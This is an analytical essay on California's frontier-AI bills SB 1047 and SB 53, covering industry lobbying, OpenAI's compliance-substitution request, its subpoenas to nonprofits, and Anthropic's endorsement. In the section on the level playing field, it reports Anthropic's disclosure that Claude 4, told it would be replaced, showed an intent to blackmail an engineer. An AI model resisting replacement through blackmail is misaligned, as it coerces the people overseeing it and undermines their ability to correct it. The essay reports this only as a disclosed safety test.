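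Opponents often described the bill as harsher than this. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated 23 August, a coalition of trade associations compared SB 1047 to making engine designers "automatically liable" for any dangerous car that somebody later built around their engine. But a duty of reasonable care does not make anyone automatically liable. The coalition's better example was a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. It asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not rule this out. The bill forbade only unreasonable risk, which left a court to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

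Critics also commonly claimed that nobody could release an open model under the bill, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote that the bill's "kill switch" requirement would devastate the open-source community. By then, the bill required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled.

Even after these corrections, there is a real objection that the threat of a lawsuit might persuade a company not to release its model's weights, since it cannot control the model afterward and has to decide beforehand whether it is safe. Supporters of the bill would say that a company ought to hesitate if its model might help someone kill thousands of people, but opponents worried that legal caution would also hold back harmless models. Wiener's answer to Meta, that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", was true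 but did not address that worry.

Organisations with less at stake than Meta shared the concern. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported the goal of responsible AI but wanted changes to avoid harming open-source developers. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. The AI Alliance, an industry group founded by IBM and Meta, warned that the bill would make start-ups rely more on proprietary systems. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that Meta would "be fine" but start-ups would die.

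Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway. Stoica may still have been right that the law would have hurt American developers.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

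The public knows Google's letter mainly for warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup attributed this quote to Google, but *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024) attributed much the same warning to Meta. The Markup gave the exact words and quoted Meta separately, so its attribution is probably right. The line is a prediction about the bill's effects and does not identify what Google wanted to change.

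Google, Meta, OpenAI and the trade associations argued as a group that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives a fuller version of this argument, which Kwon's letter did not make. The approach is sensible for most uses, since the same model can write a school essay or a fraudulent email, but it works badly for mass-casualty weapons. Using one is already a serious crime, and another rule about AI will not deter someone willing to commit mass murder, so the developer is one of the few parties a new law could influence in time.

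Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but did not join it in openly opposing the bill. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and would prefer a national law. The Markup reported that Microsoft, like Google and Meta, had sent legislators a lengthy letter. Both accounts can be true, since a company can list its concerns without formally opposing a bill. According to The Markup, the companies said little in their letters about protecting whistleblowers, one of the bill's more popular parts.

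Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill. Amazon also had a direct interest as a large cloud company, because SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to collect identifying information from some customers and assess whether they meant to train a frontier model. The trade associations complained that these checks would violate customers' privacy and drive them to foreign cloud providers. Amazon may well have agreed, but its membership in TechNet is weak evidence of its views, as Anthropic's case shows.

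### Elon Musk

On 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted, Musk posted on X that the bill was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" it. He cited the risk to the public and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, as Fortune (2024) reported. His company xAI seems to have taken no formal step, and no letter from it to the legislature or the governor is publicly known.

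People in the industry immediately speculated about Musk's motive for supporting the bill, and Mowshowitz collected their comments. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against SB 1047, suggested that Musk had moved out of California and was backing the law to hurt those who stayed. But xAI was still in California, and the bill would have covered it wherever it was based, so long as it did business there. Bindu Reddy, another critic of the bill, asked why Musk would support it when she thought it would hurt xAI, which in her view had caught up with its competitors by using open-source models and techniques. Adam Thierer accused Musk of hypocrisy for avoiding car safety regulators for a decade and for hiring AI engineers while calling AI a threat to humanity.

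Mowshowitz gave the simplest explanation, that Musk believed what he said. Musk had helped found OpenAI out of concern about AI, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Rivalry may also have played a part, since OpenAI opposed the bill and xAI competed with it. But SB 1047 would have put the same duties on both companies, so supporting it was a poor way to hurt a competitor. Sincerity is the most likely explanation, although Musk risked little by posting, and Thierer's charge of hypocrisy could also be true.

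### What would have satisfied the opponents

No single amendment would have met the companies' objections, because they disagreed with different parts of the bill. Kwon's letter mainly argued that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate frontier AI. A federal law imposing the same duties, overseen by federal agencies, would have answered nearly everything he wrote, but it would have left Meta just as responsible for altered copies of Llama.

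Sherman's main objection was about who is liable once a model is public, so ending the developer's responsibility at release would have removed much of his objection. OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed, would have gained little from that change and might have disliked it, because competitors' open models would have faced lighter duties than its own. Kwon mentioned open models only to say that the balance between open and closed ones involved investment rules and export controls and was therefore a federal matter. Regulating uses instead of development, as the trade associations wanted, would have removed the core of the bill.

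Newsom's stated reason for the veto was closest to another point in the trade associations' floor alert. The associations had complained that the bill decided which models to cover by their computing power and cost, so it would miss cheaper models that were just as dangerous. Kwon did not raise this objection in his letter.

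## OpenAI's 2025 request that federal and EU commitments count as compliance in California

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter dated 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had joined a federal or European arrangement. A year earlier, OpenAI had told Senator Wiener that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. Lehane plainly had SB 53 in mind, which was then before the Assembly, but he did not name it. OpenAI could therefore seek a very large exemption from the bill without taking a formal position on it.

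### What Lehane asked for

Lehane encouraged California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had signed a framework such as the EU Code of Practice or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI was ready to meet both conditions. It had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code, and had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations of its models.

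He also asked Newsom to keep exempting small developers, and said OpenAI would consider being the first company to sign up to such a "California Approach". He hoped other states would copy it, an idea close to what OpenAI later called reverse federalism.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) described the letter as a turnaround. OpenAI had long wanted a single set of federal rules, but a Republican attempt to add a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's federal budget bill had failed. PYMNTS also reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission to weaken parts of the Code. Since OpenAI had agreed to follow the Code anyway, it stood to gain if other governments asked for nothing more.

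### A company with a federal agreement and no safety framework

Suppose a company is large enough to be subject to SB 53's heavier duties and has signed a testing agreement with CAISI, but has never published a safety framework.

The enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires this company to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the Office of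 Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. If it publishes no framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. The CAISI agreement does not excuse the company from any of these duties, though the company could mention CAISI's tests in its reports.

Under Lehane's proposal, the same company would have complied with California's requirements on the day it signed the CAISI agreement. It would not have had to publish a framework or risk summaries. A bad test result would not have affected its compliance, because the condition was signing the agreement, with no mention of how the company's models performed or whether it acted on the findings. Lehane also did not say whether the bill's whistleblower protections would still apply.

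The letter can be read more generously. Elsewhere in it, Lehane wrote of "integrating the provisions" of the Code and of CAISI agreements into a compliance pathway, which could mean that a company would have to follow those provisions. He also offered to discuss the details with Newsom's staff. But his one specific recommendation made compliance depend on signing.

Unlike this imaginary company, OpenAI already published a safety framework. Under the proposal, it could later have weakened or dropped that framework and still complied with state law, whereas SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework.

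### Duplication and state capacity

Lehane treated a CAISI agreement and the EU Code as interchangeable, but they differ a great deal from each other and from SB 53.

| | CAISI agreement | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | No, but the EU's AI Act binds the company whether or not it signs | Yes, above the thresholds |
| What does it produce? | Federal tests of national security capabilities | A safety framework and reports to EU regulators | A safety framework, a report on each new model and incident reports |
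| What must the company publish? | Nothing | Summaries, where necessary to manage the risks | The framework and the model reports, with redactions |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody, and the company can withdraw | The European Commission, through the AI Act | California's attorney general |

Lehane mainly argued that California would duplicate duties that companies already had. This is partly true of the EU Code, since a company that follows it will already have most of the material that SB 53 requires. But one set of documents could probably satisfy both governments, because SB 53 lets the company decide what its framework contains and accepts a model report within a larger document, such as the technical report that developers usually release with a model. SB 53's main addition is that Californians could read the framework in every case, and the proposal would have removed that.

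OpenAI's argument is weak when applied to agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Letting federal staff test a model does not produce the safety framework or incident reports that SB 53 requires, and SB 53 does not require California to repeat the tests.

Lehane argued that federal and European bodies can carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He was right about the tests, but SB 53 leaves testing to the company. So did SB 1047, against which OpenAI had made a similar argument. The version of SB 53 pending when Lehane wrote would have added yearly audits by outside auditors from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Critics also doubted that CAISI had much capacity to spare. By their count it had about a dozen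 technical staff, and a federal hiring freeze made it hard to recruit more.

### China, environmental review and small firms

Lehane warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if California's aerospace industry had faced regulations that impeded innovation. He did not identify any California requirement that would slow the training or release of a model, and it is hard to find one in SB 53. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety plan. Chinese developers are also unlikely to sign agreements with CAISI, so the proposal would not have evened the competition. His point about inconsistent rules is stronger, but as of August 2025 no state had enacted a law like SB 53.

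He also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, passed in 1970, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can challenge the study in court. In a summary of the letter published the next day, OpenAI (2025) said that CEQA had made housing dramatically harder to build because people had not understood its wider effects.

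SB 53 lacks the features of CEQA that delay housing. A developer does not need the state's approval to release a model. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, so a rival or neighbourhood group cannot use them to hold up a release. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. The comparison with CEQA works better as a warning that laws can expand. CEQA's reach grew after it passed, and the legislature could later add audits and approvals to SB 53's requirement for published plans. That is a reason to watch future amendments closely, but a weak reason to exempt the largest developers from the start.

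Lehane argued that small firms struggle with compliance costs that large companies can absorb. The bill's revenue threshold already addressed this, even before the legislature raised it. His proposal would also have done little for start-ups, since the companies most likely to have signed a CAISI agreement were large. His request conflicted with that of TechNet, OpenAI's trade association in 2024, which objected to the exemption.

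### The critics' reply and the best case for the proposal

Critics circulated an annotated copy of the letter. Their main objection was that a company could sign the EU Code and then break it. Only the EU could act in that case, and it might choose not to, while California would have no way to check whether the company was complying. They also said the company could sell Californians a model that it had never offered in Europe. They pointed out that CAISI is not a regulator and that nothing obliges a company to act on what its tests find.

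In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds distinguished harmonization from substitution. Harmonization aligns definitions and cuts repeated paperwork, but each government can still enforce its own rules. Under substitution, complying with one government's rules automatically counts as complying with the other's, so the second government loses its power to enforce them. Lehane's request can fairly be described as substitution. The blogger also argued that a company sincerely interested in a national standard would campaign for a federal law with the same duties as SB 53. OpenAI had not done so.

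The critics were less convincing when they read the CEQA passage as a veiled threat to leave California. Lehane wrote that the state might fall behind other states or countries, but said nothing about OpenAI's own plans.

A better argument for OpenAI's view is that SB 53 makes companies describe their own tests but gives no government body access to a model before release. CAISI gets that access, but only from companies that volunteer. If California rewarded companies for signing up, more of them might do so, and federal testers with secret information about weapons would see more models. Lehane made a version of this point when he wrote that states should encourage developers to work with the agencies best equipped to test them. He could add that the EU Code's signatories answer to a regulator with legal powers, so a state that accepted the Code would not be relying on promises alone.

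This supports giving companies some credit for federal testing, but not excusing them from everything else. For example, California could have let a CAISI evaluation replace the audits in the earlier version of the bill while still requiring a published framework. That would have kept the incentive for federal testing, and the public would have lost much less.

Newsom's view partly matched OpenAI's. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that overseeing AI safety involves joint work with the federal government, especially on national security. He did not want businesses to face "duplicative or conflicting requirements", and he urged the legislature to align state law with federal standards if Washington adopted any. But unlike Lehane, he added the condition that the federal standards maintain or exceed SB 53's protections.

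### What SB 53 kept of the idea

The legislature narrowed SB 53 considerably after Lehane wrote, but it did not adopt his proposal. The enacted law does not mention the EU Code, and a CAISI agreement does not count as compliance.

The law accepts compliance with other rules in place of its own only for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares to the office that it will use a designated document counts as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. It then does not have to report to California unless the federal document requires it.

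The legislature also added safeguards that the letter had not proposed. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law and the attorney general can act. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. Under Lehane's plan, signing a federal or EU commitment would have counted as compliance, and California would have lost its power to enforce.

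This clause deems a company compliant only with SB 53's section on incident reporting. The duties to publish a framework and model reports are in another section. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) makes the clause sound broader than it is by describing it as a "safe harbor" for companies that comply with federal rules at least similar to "the standards under SB 53". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the clause might lay the groundwork for a national standard on incident reporting, and it could do little more than that.

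State officials who recommend updates to the law's definitions must follow a federal definition where it fits the law's purposes. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A CAISI agreement might qualify if, for example, it required a company to keep secret a test result that state law required it to publish. Even then, the company would be exempt only from the conflicting duty.

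### OpenAI's reaction to the signing

When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", which it called the most effective approach to AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported the statement and noted that OpenAI had not endorsed the bill. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI qualified its praise with "if implemented correctly". OpenAI praised the part of the law closest to its own request but not the publication duties.

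Lehane went further on LinkedIn, writing that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version laid out a clearer path to harmonization. OpenAI may have helped bring about the clause on incident reports. If so, it got a small part of what it had asked for in August, but the clause does not exempt it from any of the law's publication requirements.

Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, later wrote that the company "did not oppose SB53". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported his explanation that OpenAI had only submitted comments on harmonizing the bill with other standards. Government Technology, however, counted OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. Kwon is right about the formal record, since the committee's register does not list OpenAI as an opponent. But OpenAI asked for an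 exemption from nearly all of the bill's duties, which means it opposed most of what the bill would require of it, and the public statements do not really support the claim that it was neutral.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

Kwon wrote this while defending OpenAI against an accusation of intimidation. Elon Musk was suing the company over its move away from its original nonprofit mission, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from several small nonprofits that had criticised it. Two of them backed SB 53: Encode (formerly Encode Justice), one of the bill's sponsors, and the Midas Project, a watchdog that follows AI companies.

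*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in early August 2025, around the time of Lehane's letter, OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. On 10 October, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said it demanded, among other things, his private communications about SB 53, and that he believed OpenAI was using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

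Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he had waited to speak out until the bill was law so that a fight between Encode and OpenAI would not distract from the bill's merits. He also spoke out because Lehane claimed to have improved the bill. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, which had three full-time employees, and that Encode had objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing.

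Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that he and his organisation had also received subpoenas, although neither had taken part in Musk's case. He said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its plans to restructure.

OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit, and Kwon thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were working with Encode. He also said that it is routine to subpoena outsiders who involve themselves in a lawsuit and to have deputies deliver the subpoenas, and that the deputy had called Calvin beforehand to arrange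 a time. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, gave the same reason for the subpoenas in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, accusing the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

Kwon also published OpenAI's list of document requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints along with both men's statements. Most of the nine requests concern Musk, Meta or Encode's funding, which fits OpenAI's explanation. But in the seventh, OpenAI asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any coordination with Musk. Kwon replied that lawyers usually start with broad wording and negotiate it down. That is often true, but OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's involvement in the bill, and a separate request already covered Encode's funding. Kwon also wrote that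 OpenAI had been asking who paid for Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53, so its interest in the bill was not just a result of broad wording. He noted that the subpoena to Johnston did not mention SB 53.

None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, and its suspicion about Musk may have been sincere, since he was a competitor who was suing the company and had tried to buy it. But demanding everything an advocacy group has written about a bill while the legislature is still debating it puts pressure on the group whatever the motive, and a company with OpenAI's lawyers must have understood that. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company had many ways to engage productively on something like SB 53.

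Calvin also pointed out that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's demands for evidence in the Musk case. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported in late August that a magistrate judge had blocked further demands about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI and Meta's part in it. The ruling covered some of the same subjects as the subpoenas, but it did not decide whether OpenAI was entitled to the nonprofits' documents. Kwon said in October that evidence gathering had ended and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

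## Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and the industry's opposition to it

Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, four weeks after OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to count federal and EU commitments as compliance with state rules. Anthropic also wrote in support to the Assembly committee that was to hear the bill on 11 September. No other frontier developer publicly endorsed the bill before it passed. The main technology trade associations still opposed it, although the legislature had just cut it back to meet opponents' concerns.

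### Why Anthropic backed the bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 mainly because it relies on disclosure. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In its post, Anthropic argued that SB 53 applied this approach by making companies publish their safety work, whereas SB 1047 had tried to impose technical mandates. Amodei gave a similar account in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying he had seen "a good idea at the heart" of SB 1047 but thought its "precise tests" would soon be out of date.

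This is a little unfair to SB 1047, which would have let each company choose its own tests. But the bill would have imposed other requirements, such as being able to shut a model down, and would have let a state agency write binding rules for auditors.

"Trust but verify" also fits SB 53 less well than Anthropic implied. The July version of the bill would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030 to check that they were following their own safety frameworks. The legislature dropped the audits about ten days before Anthropic's endorsement. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that the bill was now more "trust" than "verify", because the state would depend on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn that a company had broken its promises. Anthropic did not ask for the audits to be restored, which is consistent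 with Amodei's worry in 2024 that audits might let the state dictate safety practices.

Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and, for each model, a "system card", which is a long document on what the model can do and how the company tested it. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had done this work while growing fast and making a profit, so other large companies could do it too.

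Like OpenAI, Anthropic preferred federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but it concluded that California should go ahead in the meantime.

Anthropic named three areas where it wanted regulation to go further than SB 53:

- The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was an acceptable start, but some powerful models might fall below it.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.
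- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

Anthropic did not make its support for SB 53 conditional on any of these. In 2024 it had promised to support SB 1047 only if the legislature made a long list of changes. In its letter on SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Anthropic conceded that no major bill is perfect and asked the legislature to pass this one.

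The second and third requests would have restored some of what the legislature had just removed. The July text, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required companies to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail" and explain their reasons for releasing a model. It also let the attorney general change by regulation which companies counted as large developers. In the final version, companies publish summaries, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. With the request about regulators, Anthropic also seems to have changed its mind, since in 2024 it had wanted the state to be able to raise SB 1047's computing threshold but not lower it.

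### The level playing field

Anthropic also argued that without the law, competition might lead the companies building the strongest models to do less safety work and publish less about it. If disclosure was compulsory, it said, they could compete without disclosing less.

Unlike a rival that publishes nothing, a developer that publishes detailed safety tests with every model has to pay staff to write the reports, may release its models later, and gives its critics material. Anthropic disclosed that in one experiment its Claude 4 model, told that it was about to be replaced, showed an intent to blackmail the engineer responsible. Assembly staff then cited this as a troubling case in their analysis of SB 53. A rival with a similar result could have kept quiet. As competition increases, a company that publishes its tests has more reason to stop.

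A law that requires both companies to publish removes that reason. The first company's costs barely change because it was already doing the work, but its rival has to catch up. The law also makes it harder for the first company's managers to drop the practice later.

Senator Scott Wiener's office had made the same case two months earlier in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, saying that the bill would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others into law to create a level playing field.

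Anthropic plainly stood to gain from SB 53, but that doesn't make its argument for the bill wrong. The bill's heavier duties fall only on companies with large revenues, so it is a poor fit for the common suspicion that large companies want rules only they can afford. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. The companies with the most to lose were large competitors that disclosed less than Anthropic.

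A more serious weakness in the argument is that SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework but does not say how good it has to be. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Anthropic, which had a fairly detailed policy, could end up more exposed than a competitor that had promised very little. Requiring more detail from everyone, as Anthropic suggested, would help.

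Audits would also have helped. Newsom's experts thought disclosure could start a "race to the top" on safety, but only if third parties checked what companies disclosed.

### Who was on the official record

The committee's register for the 11 September hearing has 56 entries in support, three of which are different names for Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the list. Most of the others are AI safety groups, unions, and organisations concerned with children or privacy. A few small technology companies also registered support, as did the University of California, which the bill named as the preferred home for a new public computing cluster, CalCompute.

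Nine organisations opposed the bill, and none of them is an AI developer:

| Organisation | Position | Frontier developers among its members |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Oppose unless amended | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (as of 2024) |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Oppose unless amended | Google and Meta |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose unless amended | Not clear |
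| Insights Association | Oppose unless amended | None known |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Not clear |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Not clear |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Not clear |
| "Business Software Association", probably BSA | Oppose | Microsoft, if this is BSA |
| Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | None known |

If Anthropic was still a TechNet member in September 2025, it supported a bill that its trade association opposed. It had been in a similar position over SB 1047, but this time its view was clear.

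The staff's warning that some positions might be out of date applies to supporters as well as opponents. The supporters listed in the register include Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, and the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers. Both backed earlier drafts but later told San Francisco Public Press that they were unhappy with the final whistleblower rules.

The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. KQED called Anthropic's endorsement a big win for Wiener that might help persuade Newsom. The endorsement probably mattered more to Newsom than to the legislature, given those margins, but even that is uncertain. Before Anthropic endorsed the bill, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had criticised SB 1047, told Transformer he was about 75 per cent confident SB 53 would become law by the end of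 the month.

### What the trade associations still wanted

In a joint letter to the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and listed their remaining objections.

The associations first objected that the bill's heavier duties depended on a developer's revenue. They wrote that small companies could also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's experts had made the same point and advised against thresholds based on developer size. But the associations overstated this by saying that the bill excluded small developers, since its lighter duties apply regardless of revenue. Removing the revenue test would probably not have brought DeepSeek under the bill, as the company was best known for training a strong model with relatively little computing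 power. Lowering the computing threshold might have, but the associations did not ask for that.

They also wanted the bill to say that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. Meta had raised a similar problem with SB 1047. The problem matters less under SB 53, which does not make developers liable for catastrophes, but a company could still reasonably want to know whether it must report an incident involving a copy of its model that someone else has altered.

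The associations complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. But $1 million is the maximum, and the fine depends on how serious the violation is. Their request for time to correct mistakes was more reasonable. The July amendments had included a 30-day grace period for minor violations, which the legislature seems to have dropped when it simplified the penalties.

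They also feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send to the state. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests and requires the state to restrict access to them, which answers part of the concern, but a state office could still be hacked.

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google had taken no public position on SB 53 by the time Newsom signed it, San Francisco Public Press reported the next day. Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have taken one either. Meta praised the law only after Newsom signed it.

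San Francisco Public Press counted Google and xAI among the five companies that SB 53 would cover, so both had a direct interest in the bill. It did not count Microsoft, which may have stayed silent because it had less at stake. Elon Musk's silence is a little surprising, because a year earlier he had said that California should probably pass SB 1047, and SB 53 required much less of xAI.

Companies that said nothing publicly about SB 53 may still have lobbied against it. Transformer reported that opponents were making their complaints mostly in Wiener's office, in contrast to the public campaign of 2024. They said that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. Google may have been among them, or may have left the lobbying to its trade associations.

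### What changed late in the session

Wiener added the main transparency rules to SB 53 in early July and invited all sides to help refine them. On 16 July the Assembly privacy committee made the bill stricter, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The committee added the audits and cut the number of deaths or serious injuries that would count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

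The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which released an amended version on 29 August that removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold. Wiener amended the bill again between 2 and 5 September, making the whistleblower and incident rules much narrower.

| Subject | Before the cuts | As passed | Evidence of who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | No company is on record asking for this |
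| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on critical safety risks | Encode said that AI companies pressed for narrower protection |
| Theft of model weights | Report any theft | Report only if it leads to death or injury | None |
| Model reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Report the first time | No report | None |
| Risks from internal models | Publish the assessments | Send the state confidential summaries | Trade associations had security concerns |
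| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Trade associations still thought $1 million excessive |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million | Trade associations objected to having one at all |

The change on stolen weights is the hardest to defend. Under the final law, a company whose most powerful model has been stolen does not have to tell California until someone has been hurt. By then the report is of little use as a warning, and the company may never learn that its model was involved. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that somebody who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

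Losing the audits also mattered, even though they were more than four years away. When Newsom signed the law, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said it built on his experts' recommendations, but those experts had called third-party assessment "essential". One practical argument against the audits, raised by people who commented on the experts' draft, was that there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. This was a weak reason to drop the requirement altogether, because the committee had chosen 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

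### How far the whistleblower protection shrank

SB 53 appears to protect whistleblowers before harm occurs, although San Francisco Public Press concluded in its December investigation that it leaves them unprotected until then. According to the committee's September analysis, a covered employee is protected if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which can exist before anyone is hurt. The employee can also report a breach of the law's disclosure rules, such as a misleading safety report. Wiener told the Public Press that he thought the law applied before or after harm.

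The paper was right that the law covers far fewer people. Contractors lost their protection, including the outside experts companies hire to attack their models to find weaknesses. Employees whose jobs don't involve critical safety risks lost it too, even though an engineer on another team might be the first to notice a problem.

General California law fills part of this gap because it already protects employees who report violations of state or federal law. The trade associations relied on this when they argued that AI companies did not need special rules. Because SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, an ordinary employee who reports a breach of the framework is probably reporting a violation of the law. But the general law would not clearly protect an ordinary employee, such as a software engineer, who reports something dangerous but legal, which leaves that employee in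 a weaker position than a member of the safety team.

### Who asked for the cuts

The committee's staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", so the opposition clearly influenced it. It is much harder to tell which company asked for which change.

Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". When the paper asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were unable to answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office, citing an exemption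 that allowed but did not require it to withhold them.

The best evidence concerns whistleblowers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets. He did not name the companies, and he defended the compromise, saying Encode had wanted to balance public protection against the companies' concerns. As a sponsor of the bill, Encode had some reason to defend the result but little reason to invent the pressure.

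OpenAI's role is less clear. Lehane claimed that the company had worked to improve SB 53, and KQED linked to a Politico story whose web address mentions apparent input from OpenAI and others. OpenAI therefore probably influenced the September amendments, but this evidence doesn't show which ones.

Anthropic may have influenced them too. It had hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, and after the signing its co-founder Jack Clark said in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* that Anthropic had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table". In 2024 it had asked for contractors to be taken out of SB 1047's whistleblower rules, and they were later taken out of SB 53's. This suggests that Anthropic asked again but doesn't prove it, since other companies had the same interest. There is firmer evidence that it influenced an earlier change.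 When the privacy committee added the $100 million revenue threshold in July, its staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for a transparency law.

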